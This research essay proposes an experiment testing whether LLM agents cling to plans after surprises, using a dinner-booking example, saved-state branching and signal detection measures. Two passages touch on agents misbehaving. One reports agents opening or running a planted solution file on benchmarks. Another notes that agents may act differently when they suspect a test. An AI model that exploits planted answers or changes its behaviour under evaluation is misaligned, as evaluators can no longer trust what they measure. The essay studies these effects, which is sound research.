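Nobody appears to have run the combined design proposed below, but researchers have run most of its parts. First, the researcher lets an agent get partway through its plan and saves its history and the state of its environment. The researcher then continues from that point many times, adding a surprise in half of the runs. All the runs are identical up to the saved point, so any later difference between them comes from the surprise or from chance. Ye's test of tool switching branched its sessions this way and included a control with no change.

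In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents identical inputs twice and got different outcomes in up to 18% of cases, depending on the model and the task. One continuation of each kind is therefore not enough, because a difference between them could be due to chance.

The copy also has to be exact. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a physics simulation whose saved states include how long objects have been touching, because some levels require sustained contact. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) checked their copies by running the same script from five restored clones and from the live original. For each of 200 saved states in one benchmark and 20 in another, all six runs ended in the same state. A live restaurant website would be much harder to copy, so the dinner test would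 need a simulated one.

### Four kinds of surprise

The table shows how the proposed test might work if the dinner agent has chosen a restaurant and is about to book it.

| Surprise | What happens | Better course | Harmless event in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced obstacle | The site rejects a party of six | Try another restaurant | The site is slow but accepts the booking |
| Silent failure | The confirmation shows the wrong Friday | Correct the date | The confirmation has an unusual layout but the right date |
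| Opportunity | A colleague offers a reservation for six nearby | Take it over | A colleague offers a reservation for two |
| Changed goal | The user moves the dinner to Saturday | Look for a table on Saturday | The user says one guest will be five minutes late |

The controls also contain something unusual, so an agent can't do well by changing course whenever anything odd happens. Similarly, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends including true but surprising statements alongside errors when testing how well people check AI-assisted work. If the test rewarded only catching errors, people could score better just by being more suspicious.

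Each continuation should contain only one surprise. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five models in a grid game that changed the conditions every 25 steps, moved the player to another square every 50, and made actions less reliable after 100. No model won more than half of its games. They report that some agents over-committed to early guesses about the hidden rules, but readers can't tell from the main results which change caused a failure. They also varied the difficulties one at a time, but with only five games per setting.

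*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) has the best-checked test so far for obstacles. Its software examines successful runs of command-line tasks, finds an assumption that a run relied on, such as permission to write to a folder, and makes it false. It keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 can find a way round the change at least once.

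On one set of 140 tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and gpt-oss-120b's from 78.6% to 29.4%. Across three sets of tasks, the average fall for seven models ranged from 16.5 to 30.7 percentage points. In a third version of each task, the agent was told what had changed but not how to respond. This recovered a substantial part of the loss, so much of the difficulty lay in working out what was wrong. But the changes were in place from the start, and the agents worked from a goal instead of a supplied plan, so these results do not show that agents stick to a failing plan midway through a task.

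Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) changed the goal midway in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They replayed 60% of an agent's run on a website task, then inserted a message that added, corrected or withdrew part of the request. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten further actions and 55% within 30. Agents that never received the message almost always failed the changed task, so the agents that received it and succeeded must have used it.

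The remaining failures could reflect hard tasks, so the test also needs a control in which the agent gets the final request at the start. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for eight models. The models solved significantly fewer tasks when they had to work out the final request from a conversation in which the user had changed it. But the user changed the request before the agent acted, so the agent had no half-finished plan to abandon.

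### Opportunities that agents see and ignore

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, gave agents an obvious opportunity by putting a complete solution to the task in their environment, usually as a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, they added a command whose description said it returned the complete solution. They counted how often the agent saw the solution and how often it then opened, ran or requested it.

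| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the solution in 37% of runs when the instructions told it to investigate every file it found, compared with 23% under the basic instructions. A message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant, raised the figure to 53%. More reasoning also helped. These agents could often use the opportunity but did not stop to consider it.

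An agent might reasonably regard the file as a trap or as cheating. Engländer and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning of agents that had ignored a solution, and it found none that suspected a trap. In more than 96% of these cases on SWE-bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution. But a model may leave some of its reasons out of its written reasoning, and newer models may be more wary of such files. Using a legitimate shortcut, like the colleague's reservation, would avoid the problem.

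These results are good evidence that LLM agents can miss large opportunities in plain view. They do not yet confirm the third prediction, that plan-bound agents miss opportunities more often than they miss obstacles, because the experiment gave the agents no plan and included no equally visible obstacles in the same tasks. The proposed design includes both.

### The same plan in three levels of detail

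The next part of the proposed test is to give the agent the same plan at one of three levels of detail. The coarse version has three steps: find a restaurant, book it and invite the guests. The middle version adds that the restaurant should be Italian, within a mile and well reviewed, and that the booking is for seven o'clock. The detailed version lists every search, click and form field.

*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) argues that plans with too little detail don't help an agent enough, while plans with too much make it less efficient. A coarse plan could reduce over-commitment because it leaves the agent more freedom to respond, as Suchman argued. But it could also increase over-commitment, because it has fewer steps that can fail and so fewer events will contradict it. For example, the agent can still carry out the step "find a restaurant" after the colleague has offered a table.

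The surprise should affect all three versions of the plan. The colleague's offer does this because it makes most of every version unnecessary. A redesigned booking form would break only the detailed plan, so the comparison would measure how much of the plan had broken instead of how firmly the agent held to it. The researcher should also pad the shorter versions with neutral text so that all three prompts are the same length.

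### Removing the plan

An agent may continue with a plan for reasons unrelated to the plan's text, such as habit or training. To check whether the text matters, the researcher can restart from the saved state with the plan removed. If the agent ignores the colleague's offer just as often, the text is probably not responsible. An agent with no written plan can't rewrite one, so the researcher has to look for a change in its actions, not an announcement that it is replanning.

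The experiments in *From Plan to Action* removed the plan before the run began, which can change everything the agent does from the first step. Removing the plan midway would keep the earlier steps the same. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly deletes a single search result partway through a run and replays the run from that point.

Li and colleagues show that a removal test can make an agent seem to ignore a plan that actually influences it. They chose tasks in which an agent could usefully start by looking up either of two pieces of information, A or B. In 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A first in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, in 84.9% with no plan, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. Switching the plan's priority changed the choice by almost 91 points, but removing the A-first plan changed it by only 6 because the model usually chose A even without a plan.

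That default also depended on a trivial detail, the order of the customer's records. In a follow-up with 20 retail tasks, the model without a plan chose A first 96.7% of the time, but never when the researchers reversed that order. A test of over-commitment should therefore include a plan that reaches the goal by a route the agent would not normally choose.

In another 36 tasks, Li and colleagues replayed some of the agent's work before giving it the plan, a setup close to the midway comparison proposed here. Switching the priority changed the agent's choice by 60 to 69 points, and having a plan instead of none changed it by 19 to 58 points. So the text of a plan can strongly affect an agent's next action. But nothing had gone wrong in these tasks, so following the plan was not a mistake.

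A plan's effect might fade as the run continues. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, compared a model's internal activity with and without the exchange in which it wrote its plan, while keeping its actions and observations the same. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity, so identical activity scores 0. With Llama-3.1-70B in a household simulation, the difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second.

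Mehta and Datta warn that this does not mean the model forgot the plan. The two histories differed in length, and the agent's later thoughts sometimes repeated parts of the plan, so the plan was never completely absent. In a smaller exploratory test with Qwen3, the difference grew over time. They suggest replacing the plan with filler of the same length. Researchers should also delete later repetitions of the plan and make the same cuts in every version's history.

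A test that removes the plan should keep the facts the agent needs, such as the number of guests, and keep the history consistent with the world. Pakhomov and colleagues edited the histories of agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value, accuracy on the remaining entries fell from 50% to 44%, because the grid still held the wrong one. A note explaining the mistake and giving the right value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a neutral note.

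The full design combines four texts (three versions of the plan and one neutral text) with four surprises, each of which has a control, for 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 conditions. At 100 continuations per condition, each agent produces 3,200 continuations, spread over many tasks.

### What to measure

The proposed measures start from the step at which evidence for the better course appears in the agent's context.

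- Delay before revision is the number of steps from that point to the first action that serves the better course.
- Wasted steps are the actions in between that serve only the old plan. Checking the evidence does not count as waste.
- Opportunities taken is the share of runs in which the agent used an opportunity, out of those in which it saw one.
- Unneeded revisions is the share of control runs in which the agent abandoned a plan that was still good.

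Suppose the dinner agent reads the colleague's offer at step 12, reads restaurant reviews at steps 13 and 14, checks the table size at step 15, and accepts at step 16. The delay is four steps, and the two spent on reviews were wasted.

Some agents will never change course, and leaving them out would make the average delay look too short. It is better to report the share of agents that have changed course after five steps, ten steps and so on, as Zou and colleagues did for success. A step limit can also hide late corrections. In the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, 71% of continuations used all 24 steps allowed, so some may have ended before the agent could correct course.

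### Revising more without judging better

Revisions after surprises mean little without the number of unneeded revisions. Signal detection theory combines the two. Let H be the share of surprise runs in which the agent revises, and F the share of control runs in which it does so. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the two standard formulas:

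d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that the agent is better at telling surprises from harmless events. A positive c means that it is reluctant to revise, and a negative c that it revises readily. The figures for these two agents are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Revises after a surprise | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Revises in a control | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
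| d′ | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
| c | 0.77 | −0.42 |

Agent B revises twice as often as Agent A after a surprise, but it discriminates less well because it also revises in half of the controls. Both agents make the right decision in 130 of 200 runs, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in two real models on a test of when to call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma seldom called the tool, while Phi called it most of the time.

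Which agent is better depends on how common surprises are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Agent B misses 40 fewer surprises per 100 surprise runs but makes 40 more unneeded revisions per 100 ordinary runs. If one run in ten contains a surprise, agent B is better only if missing a surprise is more than nine times as harmful as making an unneeded revision.

A hundred runs of each kind are enough to show that the agents differ in readiness, but not that agent A discriminates better. The difference in d′ is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.29. A difference of that size would need about 900 runs of each kind per agent to be statistically significant. If an agent revises in none or all of the runs, z is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also describes, adds one half to the number of revisions and one to the number of runs.

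The same calculation can show how the plan's text affects an agent. Suppose agent A, with the plan removed, changed course in 65 surprise runs and 15 controls. Its d′ would be 1.42, which would suggest that the plan had made it worse at recognising when to change. If the figures were 65 and 28, d′ would be 0.97, about the same as with the plan, and the plan would mainly have made the agent more reluctant to change. Dong and colleagues shifted several models' readiness to act without significantly changing their sensitivity, which shows that the two can change separately.

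### What could mislead the test

An agent that suspects a test may look for surprises more carefully than it would in ordinary use. The controls would reveal this if the agent also reacts to the harmless events, but they may not if it only becomes more careful. Realistic surprises reduce the risk. Singh and colleagues had a language model rate how plausible each of their changes would be in practice. Separately reporting runs in which the agent mentions a test would also help, although an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it.

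Some surprises may be impossible to detect from what the agent saw. To check, a researcher can give the log up to that point, without the plan, to people who don't know what the surprise was and ask them which course is better. If they can't tell, the run can't show whether the agent over-committed. The researcher can also tell the agent what has changed, as Singh and colleagues did. If the agent still fails, it probably can't carry out the alternative.

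Language models are also unreliable judges of what happened in a log. Pakhomov and colleagues note that no model judge exceeds 70% precision, meaning at least three in ten of the errors a judge reports are not errors, so they scored their agents against known answers instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that longer logs make model judges more likely to reject correct work. If so, agents that revise late would be judged more harshly partly because their logs are longer. The safest approach is to choose surprises where the better course starts with a recognisable action, such as replying to the colleague, that an ordinary program can find in the log.
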